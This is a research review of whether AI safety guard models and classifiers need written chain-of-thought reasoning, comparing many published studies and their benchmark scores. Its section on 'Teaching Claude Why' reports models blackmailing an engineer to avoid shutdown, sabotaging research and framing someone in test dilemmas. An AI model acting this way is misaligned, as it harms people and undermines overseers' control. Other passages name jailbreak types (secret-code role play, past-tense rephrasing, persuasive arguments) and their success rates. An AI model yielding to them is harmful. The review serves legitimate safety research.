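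Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. To multiply 12 × 34, for example, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. It writes every number backwards, which makes the task easier. Deng and colleagues then delete the first symbol of the working and continue training, so that the model learns to work without it. They delete the next symbol, and so on, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. In the experiments, they usually removed eight symbols per pass through the training data.

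When GPT-2 Small was trained only on questions and answers, it got 29% of the multiplications of two four-digit numbers right and none of those with nine-digit numbers. When it was trained on written steps that were gradually removed, it got 99% of the nine-digit problems right and answered eleven times as fast as a version that wrote out its steps.

The model can't have done this by remembering cases, because there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set had 808,000 examples. The result therefore doesn't fit Logan's theory, in which practice stores past answers. It looks more like the compiled procedures in Anderson's theory. But the test numbers were the same length as the training numbers, so we can't tell whether the procedure would still work if the task changed slightly.

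The training was also fragile. Removing sixteen symbols per pass instead of eight made it fail on seven-digit numbers. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random starting point, yet one succeeded and the other failed. With eleven digits, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to zero when all the written working was removed, but with part of it left, accuracy stayed above 70% and the model ran four times as fast as with all of it.

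The method recovered some of the benefit of written reasoning on school maths problems. The last row of the table shows how much of the gap between the first two rows the method closed.

| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 13% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| Writes out its steps | 41% | 44% | 74% | 68% |
| Steps gradually removed | 30% | 35% | 31% | 51% |
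| Share of the benefit kept | 61% | 67% | 7% | 43% |

Phi-3 was the best of the four models when it could write out its steps, but it lost almost all of that advantage when the steps were removed. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reasons well in writing will still do well without writing out its reasoning.

### How much reasoning fits into a direct answer?

A language model computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. When it writes out a step, it can use that step as input for the next pass, so a long chain of thought, as researchers call such written reasoning, allows a long sequence of dependent computations. A model that answers directly has to fit the whole computation into its layers. GPT-2 Small has twelve, far fewer than the steps in a nine-digit multiplication, so it presumably learned to do many of those steps in parallel.

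Deleting the written reasoning from the beginning succeeded, but deleting it from the end worked much less well. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions in the question, whereas the late steps depend on the early ones and must be computed in the few positions that remain.

Much of the later research doesn't require the model to answer at once. It uses latent reasoning, in which the model first takes extra computational steps without putting them into words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares ways of training such models. Coconut trains only on the final answer, while CODI trains the student to follow the teacher's reasoning as a whole. SIM-CoT adds a training signal for each hidden step, which makes training more stable. The success of these models is only weak evidence about classifiers that answer without the extra steps.

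The kind of model also seems to matter. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that models already trained to reason at length can absorb their own reasoning. They then solve hard problems almost as efficiently as ordinary models do, and still outperform them. Ordinary models collapse when they have to rely on their own reasoning, without outside examples to imitate. This may partly explain why Llama 2, an ordinary chat model, failed to absorb its own solutions to the maths problems.

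Most decisions about whether a message is harmful probably need few steps that depend on earlier ones, so they are probably more like comparing two replies than doing long multiplication. But some need several, as when a classifier has to decode a disguised request, work out what the user wants, find the relevant rule and then check for an exception. The general experiments' failures on long multiplication and school maths are the better guide to these cases.

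### Refusals and shortcuts

Research on safety training addresses unfamiliar cases more directly, but most of it concerns assistants that still reason when they answer. In the next four studies, the models write out their reasoning either routinely or when they treat a request as suspicious. The studies can show that training on reasoning helps, but not how much of the benefit would remain in a model that no longer writes out its reasoning.

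The usual way to make an assistant safe is refusal training, in which it learns to answer harmful requests with a short apology. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, argue that this teaches superficial shortcuts. They trained one set of models on refusals to 5,000 harmful requests, along with 30,000 harmless examples. For another set, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write reasoning about the same harmful requests, following guidelines on how to reason. They kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, removed the guidelines from the prompts, and trained the models to produce both the reasoning and the reply. These models still write the reasoning when in use, but the user doesn't see it.

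They tested the models on plain harmful requests, which resembled the training data, and on four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training). The table shows how often each kind of request produced harmful content.

| Request | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
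| Role play about a secret code | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Request put in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive argument | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

A test on plain requests would have shown hardly any difference between the two kinds of training. With more refusal training, the smaller model did better on plain requests but worse on three of the four jailbreaks than a version that had seen only 800 harmful requests. This resembles the water-jar experiment in which people with more practice did worse on altered problems. However, the larger training set also had twice as many harmless examples for each harmful one, which may have made the model more willing to comply. The 70B model got worse on only one jailbreak.

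Wang and colleagues found support for the idea of shortcuts in the models' internal states. In the model trained on refusals, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, but jailbreaks were mixed in with harmless requests. In the model trained to reason, nearly all the jailbreaks were separate from the harmless requests.

They also argue that the refusal-trained models already had the knowledge to resist jailbreaks but failed to use it. When they sampled 64 replies to each prompt and counted an attack as failed if any reply was safe, the success rate of persuasive arguments against the 8B model fell from 92% to 32%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused 5% of the time at random, with no understanding of the request, would refuse at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time.

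In a smaller experiment, 30% of the online jailbreaks worked on a model trained on reasoning without any self-checking, almost as many as the 31.5% that worked after refusal training. Adding a step in which the model scored the safety of its own reasoning cut this to 11%. In one example, the model gave its draft a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. The rate fell to 4.5% when training also required the model to take the scores into account in its final answer.

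Two rival methods in the same study provide the strongest evidence against the claim that safety requires written reasoning. Both act directly on a model's internal representations during training, without teaching it to write out reasoning. Attacks using persuasive arguments succeeded against these models 4% and 2% of the time, compared with 26% for a reasoning model built on the same base. One refused many more harmless requests, and the other had trained on the test that measures such refusals, so the methods' full drawbacks are hard to judge. Still, the results show that a model can resist unfamiliar attacks without deliberating in words. This is encouraging for fast classifiers, though they may need a different kind of training from imitating verdicts.

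Reasoning had a clear advantage when Wang and colleagues added a rule at the time of use. They tested an automated attack that often invents characters and scenarios, and put a guideline about such roles before each request. The attack's success rate fell from 58% to 4% against the 70B reasoning model, but only from 94% to 84% against the 70B refusal model.

### Training on reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*

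*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied actions as well as answers. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer when the model was about to be shut down. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

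Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant also did the right thing in these responses, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

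In another training set, users, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemmas. They asked for advice on situations where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave and why. On the original tests, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour, where training on the test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour.

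The reasons may not account for all of this, because the experiments also varied the situations covered in training. The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because both sets of responses showed good behaviour in the same sort of dilemma. The result on the broader audit also depends on which situations the training covered, and the test-like training seems to have included well-reasoned responses too. But training on unfamiliar situations was not enough by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step that rewrote the advice, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than without any training.

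In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, without any demonstrations, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues note that they can't fully explain why these methods work and that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

For fast classifiers, the main limitation is that the trained model may have behaved well because it had learned to write out its reasoning before deciding. The training data didn't use Claude's separate thinking mode, but the visible replies included the reasons. In a sample from the blackmail test, the trained model listed five options and considered the ethics of each before deciding. If its good behavior depended on this reasoning, a version that had to act immediately could lose much of the improvement.

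### What remains of the original model

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about safety rules. A teacher model sees a request and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and a reply. Developers remove the policy and train a student model on the request, reasoning and reply, so that it learns to recall the rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this method with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

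Larger teachers gave safer replies to the training requests, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers also weakened abilities unrelated to safety. The largest student's scores on general knowledge and maths fell by about half when it learned from the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The students had learned to reason about safety, but they still sometimes ended with a harmful reply, often by chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each request, many of the requests that had drawn a harmful reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. They suspected that the harmful replies were behavior left over from the original model, before safety training. To check, they compared the internal states of the original and trained models on the same reply, and found them more alike for harmful replies than for safe ones.

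They then used this to pick the one of the eight replies on which the two models differed most. This cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, while picking at random made almost no difference. Picking the reply in which the model was most confident made attacks considerably more successful.

The similarity doesn't quite prove where the harmful replies came from. Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to harmful requests, so any reply that ignores the training will tend to look like the original model's. But the success of the selection method suggests that the old behaviour was still available after training, even though the student could reason in the new way. Similarly, the old targets kept drawing the attention of Shiffrin and Schneider's subjects after they had been told about the new ones. A classifier built on an existing language model could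 have the same problem, with no chain of thought in which to catch it.

### Reasoning only when a request looks suspicious

Reasoning about every request uses a lot of compute, which is a particular problem for small models that run on phones. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to reason only where it seemed necessary. They began with ordinary deliberative alignment, then looked for jailbreaks that had fooled the original model. They trained the student to reason about those jailbreaks but to respond directly to harmless requests and openly harmful ones.

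Their best teacher was a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. A much larger teacher produced a worse student, perhaps because the teacher's reasoning was too complex to imitate, and a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. This comparison used only one student and 250 test prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang found no such simple relation to size in their larger set of pairings.

On a test of elaborate jailbreaks, the 1.5B model used safety reasoning on 80% of the prompts, and 6.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 23.3% after refusal training and 11.7% after standard deliberative alignment. Most of the improvement over deliberative alignment seems to come from the choice of teacher, since 6.5% of the attacks succeeded against a version that reasoned about every prompt. The model never used safety reasoning on general questions, and its answers to one common-sense test averaged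 31 tokens instead of 317.

Of these safety methods, only EASE teaches a model to reason about safety and then trains it to give many of its answers without reasoning. Those answers might show whether any of the reasoning carried over. The 1.5B model reasoned about only two or so of 313 plain harmful requests. It gave three harmful replies and the refusal-trained version gave five, a difference too small to mean much.

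The difference was larger on a set of 370 malicious requests from real conversations. The refusal-trained model gave harmful replies to 64 of them, the model that reasoned about every request to 45, and EASE to 44, although EASE reasoned about only 51. EASE gave 20 fewer harmful replies than the refusal-trained model, and the 51 requests it reasoned about could account for the whole difference. The result therefore doesn't show that training on reasoning made EASE's direct answers safer.

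## Does a guard model that reasons judge better than one that only labels?

Developers can use a separate guard model to judge whether a user's prompt or an assistant's reply is harmful, instead of relying on the assistant to refuse. Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others give only a label. A developer can remove the reasoning without losing accuracy if it doesn't improve the verdicts. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they have trained and tested their models in different ways.

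They usually report F1, a score out of 100. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that are harmful and the share of harmful messages that the guard flags (its recall), so a guard has to do well on both to score high.

### The case for reasoning

For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 examples of prompts and replies from four public datasets that already had harm labels. They showed GPT-4o each example with its correct label and had it write step-by-step reasoning to match. Then they trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning before the label. In a final stage, they sampled several outputs per example, kept the examples the model got right only some of the time, and trained it to prefer the right outputs.

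The largest model averaged 84.1 on three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. GPT-4o scored 78.6 when prompted to reason. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model of the same size, scored 63.3, and WildGuard, a 7B guard that gives only labels, scored 82.0.

These models had different training data, so Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama models on labels alone. Before the final stage, the 1B model scored 81.0 with reasoning and 74.7 without it, and the 8B model scored 83.3 and 67.5. But the label-only 8B model's score was suspiciously low, seven points below the label-only 1B model and 14 below WildGuard. Much of the shortfall came from recognizing refusals, where it scored 57 and WildGuard scored 90. A fault in the training or the output format seems a more likely cause than the lack of reasoning.

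*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison. The NVIDIA researchers trained one copy of an 8B Llama model to give only labels and another to reason first, both on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training dataset. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, again after seeing the correct labels. Averaged over nine tests, the Llama model scored 83.2 without reasoning and 84.1 with it. Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 80.7 without reasoning and 83.0 with it.

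They also gave the guards new policies at the time of use. One set, DynaGuardrail, includes bans on financial and tax advice. The other, CoSA, describes settings with unusual standards, such as a game that allows slurs. Reasoning helped the Llama model with new policies, raising its score from 81.8 to 88.2 on CoSA but only from 87.1 to 87.6 on DynaGuardrail. It is doubtful that reasoning helped Gemma, whose average over both sets rose only from 83.1 to 83.4 and whose score on the ban on tax advice fell from 87.4 to 74.5.

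Long reasoning was often unnecessary. When Sreedhar and colleagues cut the reasoning in each training example from about 15 sentences to one, the Llama model's average on the ordinary tests stayed at 84.1. Its average on the new policies dropped from 87.8 to 85.4, but Gemma did slightly better on those policies with the shorter reasoning.

Sreedhar and colleagues also claim that reasoning reduces the training data needed, which is harder to assess. A model trained to reason on 5,000 examples did as well as one trained on the whole dataset, and one trained on 500 examples for 50 passes came within about a point. But they don't report how a label-only model does with the same small samples, so small samples may be enough simply because the data is repetitive.

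### Explaining after the verdict

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, reversed the order by building a guard that gives its label first and then a critique explaining it. They trained Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled conversations, with critiques written by GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. For comparison, they trained another copy on the labels alone.

| Test | Labels only | Labels, then critiques |
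|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (the training source) | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |

The model writes its critique after the label, so the critique can't influence the label, and the gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix must come from what the model learned in training. A test on BeaverTails alone would have shown a small loss. Wen and colleagues also tried putting the explanation first, which lowered accuracy on BeaverTails from 81.2% to 78.1%. This agrees with Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, where the small student models that learned to explain but answered directly did best.

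Sreedhar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they trained to reason on half of its examples and to give only labels on the rest. On the ordinary tests, it scored 84.7 when it gave only a label and 84.6 when it reasoned. ThinkGuard is therefore evidence for training on reasons, but not for having the model write them out before each verdict.

### Removing only the reasoning

Na (2026) argues in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that the reasoning does not improve accuracy. Na used GuardReasoner's training data to train each of two language models twice, once on reasoning followed by labels and once on labels alone. The data, schedule and scoring stayed the same. The table gives the average F1 over three training runs.

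| Base model | Reasoning, then label | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1.24 billion parameters) | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 (220 million) | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (395 million) | – | 82.90 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a kind of model that reads a whole text at once and classifies it instead of generating more text, so it can't write out any reasoning. Na calls the guard built on it LeanGuard. In Na's tests, LeanGuard beat the released GuardReasoner-1B's score of 82.05 while using about a hundredth of the computation. Its lead was much larger when the guards could flag at most 1% of harmless messages.

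The first row matters most because its two versions differ only in the reasoning. It also casts further doubt on GuardReasoner's own comparison. Na's label-only model scored almost seven points higher than the one Liu and colleagues trained, with essentially the same data and a base model of the same size. Nearly all the benefit that Liu and colleagues attributed to reasoning in the 1B model disappears when Na's model is the control.

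Na's training may have been too light for a model to learn to reason. Na made one pass through the data and, for the Llama model, adjusted only a small set of added weights. Liu and colleagues made three passes, adjusted all the weights and then added the final stage, but even their full recipe beat Na's label-only Llama model by only 0.63 points.

Model size is a more serious limitation. Hsieh and colleagues found that very small models write poor explanations, so a 1B model may gain little from its own reasoning. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3B either, because GuardReasoner-3B scored 82.50 and didn't beat the encoder. But Na reports no label-only model of that size for comparison. GuardReasoner-8B, which Na didn't test, scored higher than LeanGuard in its developers' own evaluation.

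*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) extends the argument to guards that also read images. ResponseGuard, a label-only model with 2 billion parameters, scored 77.3 on harmful replies, and a version of GuardReasoner with 3 billion parameters scored 76.6. On harmful prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because it did better on images. The two guards have different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

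Speed matters more for replies than for prompts, because the user is already waiting for the answer. The reasoning guard took about ten seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took about 0.07 seconds, so ResponseGuard can check a reply after every sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful replies before they ended, but at the same setting it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

### Does the verdict come before the reasoning?

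Na attributes these results to reasoning guards reaching a verdict before they write any reasoning, then writing a justification for it. To test this, Na had a text-only reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input. The majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. In the image study, regenerating the reasoning changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images, and longer reasoning was no more likely to end in a correct verdict.

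But stable verdicts show only that the reasoning is consistent, not whether the verdicts depend on it. A person who does the same long multiplication five times will usually get the same answer each time, and the answer still depends on the working. Also, 5% is not negligible when the best guards differ by a point or two. The result on length is weak too, because hard cases may prompt longer reasoning, which would hide any benefit from the extra length.

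Na's other test used a probe, a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations. Na trained the probe to separate harmful from harmless cases using only activations recorded at the verdict, then applied it unchanged to activations from early and midway through the reasoning. Its average confidence that a message was harmful was about 0.67 both at the early point and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict "is fixed before the chain is written".

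But the early reading is taken partway through the reasoning, so it can't show what the model would have answered before writing anything. A flat average could also hide cases that moved in opposite directions. A more direct test would compare the early reading with the final verdict case by case, especially where the early reading was wrong. Having the trained guard answer without reasoning would also help.

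If Na is right, the way these guards were trained may be the cause. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 already had the correct label when they wrote the guards' training examples, so the reasoning in each example leads to a known answer. A model that imitates these examples may learn to justify a verdict rather than work one out. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tasks about what other people believe. Models often start from one of the answer options and look for reasons to support it, and they do better when they have to reason before matching their conclusion to an option.

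### Arguing both sides

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, tried to train a guard model whose reasoning doesn't start from the answer. They gave their base model, an 8B Llama, each prompt without its label. The model wrote the strongest case that the prompt was safe, then the strongest case that it was unsafe, and then compared the two. They then trained the model on these texts together with the correct labels.

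They also changed how the training counts errors. Ordinary training averages the error over every token of the output. If a guard writes 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-token label, the label accounts for only about 0.3% of the total. Islam and colleagues instead average the error within each part of the output and then add up the parts:

total loss = λ₁ × reasoning loss + λ₂ × label loss + …

The weights λ set how much each part counts, regardless of its length. The remaining terms cover things such as formatting and the phrases the guard cites as evidence.

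Islam and colleagues trained models on each of three datasets separately and tested every model on all three. The table shows average results for harmful prompts, separating tests on the dataset a model was trained on from tests on the other two.

| Training | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without reasoning, ordinary loss | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Plain reasoning, ordinary loss | 74.5 | 67.3 |
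| Two-sided reasoning, ordinary loss | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Plain reasoning, new loss | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Two-sided reasoning, new loss | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With the ordinary loss, both kinds of reasoning did much worse than no reasoning. Na also trained the reasoning models with an ordinary loss, so that experiment may have understated how well reasoning can work. But even with the new loss, plain reasoning was no better than bare labels on data from other sources. Two-sided reasoning gained 1.5 points on that data, mostly from the model trained on ToxicChat.

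Even this small gain may not be due to reasoning, because Islam and colleagues never tried the new loss on a model that doesn't reason. Their label-only model also had to produce formatting and evidence phrases, which could outweigh its labels in the same way. A later guard that replaces the written arguments with latent reasoning beat its teacher on four of six tests from other sources, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026).

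### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Many of the tests in this debate come from the same collections as the training data. Six of GuardReasoner's 13 benchmarks come from its four training sources. A seventh, SafeRLHF, is borderline because Liu and colleagues list its training set among their sources but count no examples from it. Those six alone account for about 70% of the weight in the overall average. Na used the same data and average for LeanGuard, so that result also mainly measures performance on familiar kinds of messages.

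GuardReasoner-8B beat WildGuard on all seven related benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 8 points. Of the six unrelated ones, it tied on one, trailed by about a point or less on four, and trailed by seven points on the prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, which is 21 points behind GuardReasoner overall, beat it on HarmBench prompts and on OpenAI Moderation. GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard therefore seems to come from its wider training data, and the comparison provides no evidence that reasoning helped it with unfamiliar sources.

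Errors in the benchmarks could be hiding an advantage from reasoning. Liu and colleagues had three people re-examine GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes. After their corrections, its score on OpenAI Moderation rose from 72.0 to 83.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 79.7 to 77.7. But the corrections were bound to favour GuardReasoner, because the annotators reviewed only the cases it had supposedly got wrong and could see its explanations.

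The NVIDIA experiment is a fairer test, because its models trained only on WildGuardMix and differed only in the reasoning.

| Test | Llama 8B, labels | Llama 8B, reasoning | Gemma 4B, labels | Gemma 4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard prompts (training source) | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| WildGuard replies (training source) | 77.1 | 78.5 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.4 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 75.8 |
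| XSTest replies | 87.9 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| ToxicChat | 71.7 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| JailbreakBench replies | 86.1 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Aegis prompts | 84.2 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| Aegis replies | 81.2 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.0 |

On the two tests from the training source, reasoning added about half a point on average with either model. On the seven others, it added 1.0 point with Llama and 2.8 with Gemma. This is the best evidence that reasoning helps more with unfamiliar material, but Llama's gains come almost entirely from OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. On the other five unfamiliar tests, the Llama model did slightly worse with reasoning.

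Na's guards show hints of the same pattern. On replies from HarmBench, which is not among GuardReasoner's training sources, LeanGuard scored 81.6 and GuardReasoner-1B scored 84.5. ResponseGuard also scored lower than the reasoning guard it was compared with on HarmBench and XSTest replies, although it scored higher on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, the two largest text sets. But WildGuard, which gives only labels, did slightly better than GuardReasoner-8B on both HarmBench and XSTest replies.

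For models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, reasoning adds an estimated one to three points on unfamiliar sources. Na found no overall gain in a matched comparison at 1 billion parameters, but didn't report results separately for unfamiliar sources. The estimate applies to new collections of mostly well-known harms, and unforeseen kinds of harm could be a harder test.

### Where should reasoning help?

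Research on other tasks suggests when reasoning is likely to help. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models with and without a chain of thought. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models gave a similar result. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the benefit came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

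Most moderation looks more like the tasks where reasoning added little, which fits Na's results. But some of the exceptions Sprague and colleagues found resemble difficult moderation. Reasoning helped with legal arguments and with a moral test that requires two separate judgments at once. It also helped moderately with murder mysteries in which the culprit must have had a motive, the means and an opportunity. A policy that forbids a request when two conditions hold and no exception applies has much the same structure. Guards trained to reason may behave differently, however, from the models Sprague and colleagues studied, which were prompted to reason.

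Prompted reasoning did help one general model, GPT-4o, with moderation, raising its average in the tests by Liu and colleagues from 73.7 to 78.6. The largest gains included OpenAI Moderation (62.3 to 76.8) and XSTest replies (65.1 to 86.9), the same two tests on which the NVIDIA Llama model gained most. The older GPT-4 scored well on both without reasoning and hardly improved. The scoring method may explain part of GPT-4o's gain. The model declined to judge more than a third of the messages, and Liu and colleagues counted each non-answer as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". If the reasoning prompt made it decline less often, its score would have risen without any better judgment.

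More thinking can also make answers worse. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models grasp what a speaker wanted when the literal meaning was misleading. But on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, the model sometimes started with the right answer and changed it to a wrong one after further thinking. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that longer deliberation about other people's beliefs was associated with more failures, and that capping its length reduced them. Moderation involves both wording and intent, so reasoning could improve some verdicts and worsen others while the average barely changes. The NVIDIA results for separate tests seem to fit this pattern.

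Na suggests that the differences may also be small because the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B even when each input was limited to 512 tokens, because most of the test messages are short or have the decisive content near the start. These benchmarks include few long conversations in which a guard must connect a remark at the start with a request at the end.

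Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine conditions, decisions that require looking something up, and prompts whose intent is ambiguous. Neither of Na's studies tests these cases separately. The CoSA policies come closest to doing so, since some contradict the rules the guards learned in training. Reasoning added 6.4 points on the CoSA policies with Llama and 1.9 with Gemma.

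## How much is lost when a guard model learns from reasoning but runs without it?

In 2026, several groups trained guard models on written reasoning and then ran them without it, to try to keep its benefit while avoiding its delay. Some of these guards output a label immediately, while others first run a few steps of latent reasoning.

### Trained to reason, made to answer at once

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 4 billion parameters, trained at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The training set had about 812,000 prompts and replies. For each one, the language model GLM-5.1 wrote out its reasoning and then labels for the intent (normal, risky or an attack), the category of risk, and the safety of the content (safe, unsafe or borderline).

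The researchers trained several versions of the guard, varying how many training examples contained the reasoning. They then switched the reasoning off, so that every version gave only its labels. The table shows average F1 on ten sets of prompts and seven sets of replies.

| What the training examples contain | Prompts | Replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, without intent | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
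| Labels, with intent | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Labels with intent, and reasoning in every example | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| The same, with reasoning in half of the examples | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| The same, with reasoning in all borderline examples and half of the rest | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

The guard scored 2.8 points lower when every training example included reasoning than when it was trained on labels alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in format between training and use. In training, the labels always followed written reasoning, so the guard learned to predict them from that reasoning. In use, it had to produce the labels straight after the message, which it had not been trained to do. Leaving the reasoning out of half the examples gave it some training in this format and recovered part of the loss.

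The 2.8 points therefore don't measure how much the reasoning contributed to the guard's judgment. To measure that, we would need the same guard's score with its reasoning switched on, which the study doesn't report.

Without its reasoning, the guard seems to have become more lenient. Its F1 score on HarmBench prompts fell from 99.5 to 80.5. Every prompt in that collection is harmful, so a guard can't raise a false alarm there, and an F1 of 80.5 means it missed about a third of them. On OpenAI Moderation, where guards often flag too much, the score rose from 76.8 to 81.3. Soar similarly learned to accept any parcel because its shortened rule had lost the check for forbidden items.

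The versions in the last two rows of the table differ in fewer than 3% of their training examples, because only 5.5% of the examples were borderline and half of those already had reasoning in the earlier version. Yet their averages differ by two points. Liu, Miao and colleagues present this as a success for reasoning about hard cases. Either borderline cases are remarkably instructive, or the scores vary a good deal from one training run to the next. They report only one score per version, so we can't tell which.

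The gain over training on labels alone is only 0.4 points, but scores on individual benchmarks changed much more, in both directions. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, the score rose from 87.4 to 93.6. On Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that assistants should refuse, it fell from 79.8 to 70.2.

Two further stages of training raised the average to 87.8. The researchers first ran the best guard in the table three times on each training example. They retrained it on the correct reasoning and labels for the examples it got wrong all three times, which brought the average to 86.4. For the examples it got right once or twice, they trained it to prefer its right outputs to its wrong ones, which added another 1.4 points. The final guard beat Qwen3Guard-8B (85.8), a label-only guard twice its size. But the researchers didn't train a label-only version of their own guard with the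 same two stages. We can't attribute the 87.8 to reasoning, because the extra training on hard cases might have helped a label-only version just as much.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a better control in *REALGUARD*, whose guard was called LatentGuard in an earlier version. They took the three trained GuardReasoner models, which already wrote out reasoning before their labels, and trained copies of each further, in different ways. The table shows the average F1 for harmful requests, refusals and harmful replies.

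| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GuardReasoner) | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| With written reasoning | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| On labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| With latent reasoning (RealGuard) | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

The models in the third row first learned to reason about harm and were then trained to answer immediately, which makes them the closest match in this research to a person whose deliberate judgment has become automatic. Compared with the original, the 1B model scored 0.2 points lower, the 3B model 0.5 points higher and the 8B model a point lower.

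Most of the 8B model's loss came from recognizing refusals, where its score fell from 89.9 to 87.4. On harmful requests, the label-only models scored about half a point higher than the originals at all three sizes. Each result comes from a single training run, and most of the test messages come from the same sources as the training data. On such familiar material, a guard that has learned to reason can apparently skip the reasoning with very little loss in performance, provided that its developers train it to answer directly.

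Another way to avoid the format mismatch is to train the model to answer and to explain as separate tasks, as Hsieh and colleagues did with small models. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) applies a similar idea to general text classifiers, which learn from written reasoning but don't write any when they run. The benefit depended on reasoning that agreed with the labels. Removing the reasoning or mismatching it with the examples substantially reduced accuracy, especially on questions about cause and about whether one statement follows from another. The experiments covered seven language-understanding tasks but not moderation.

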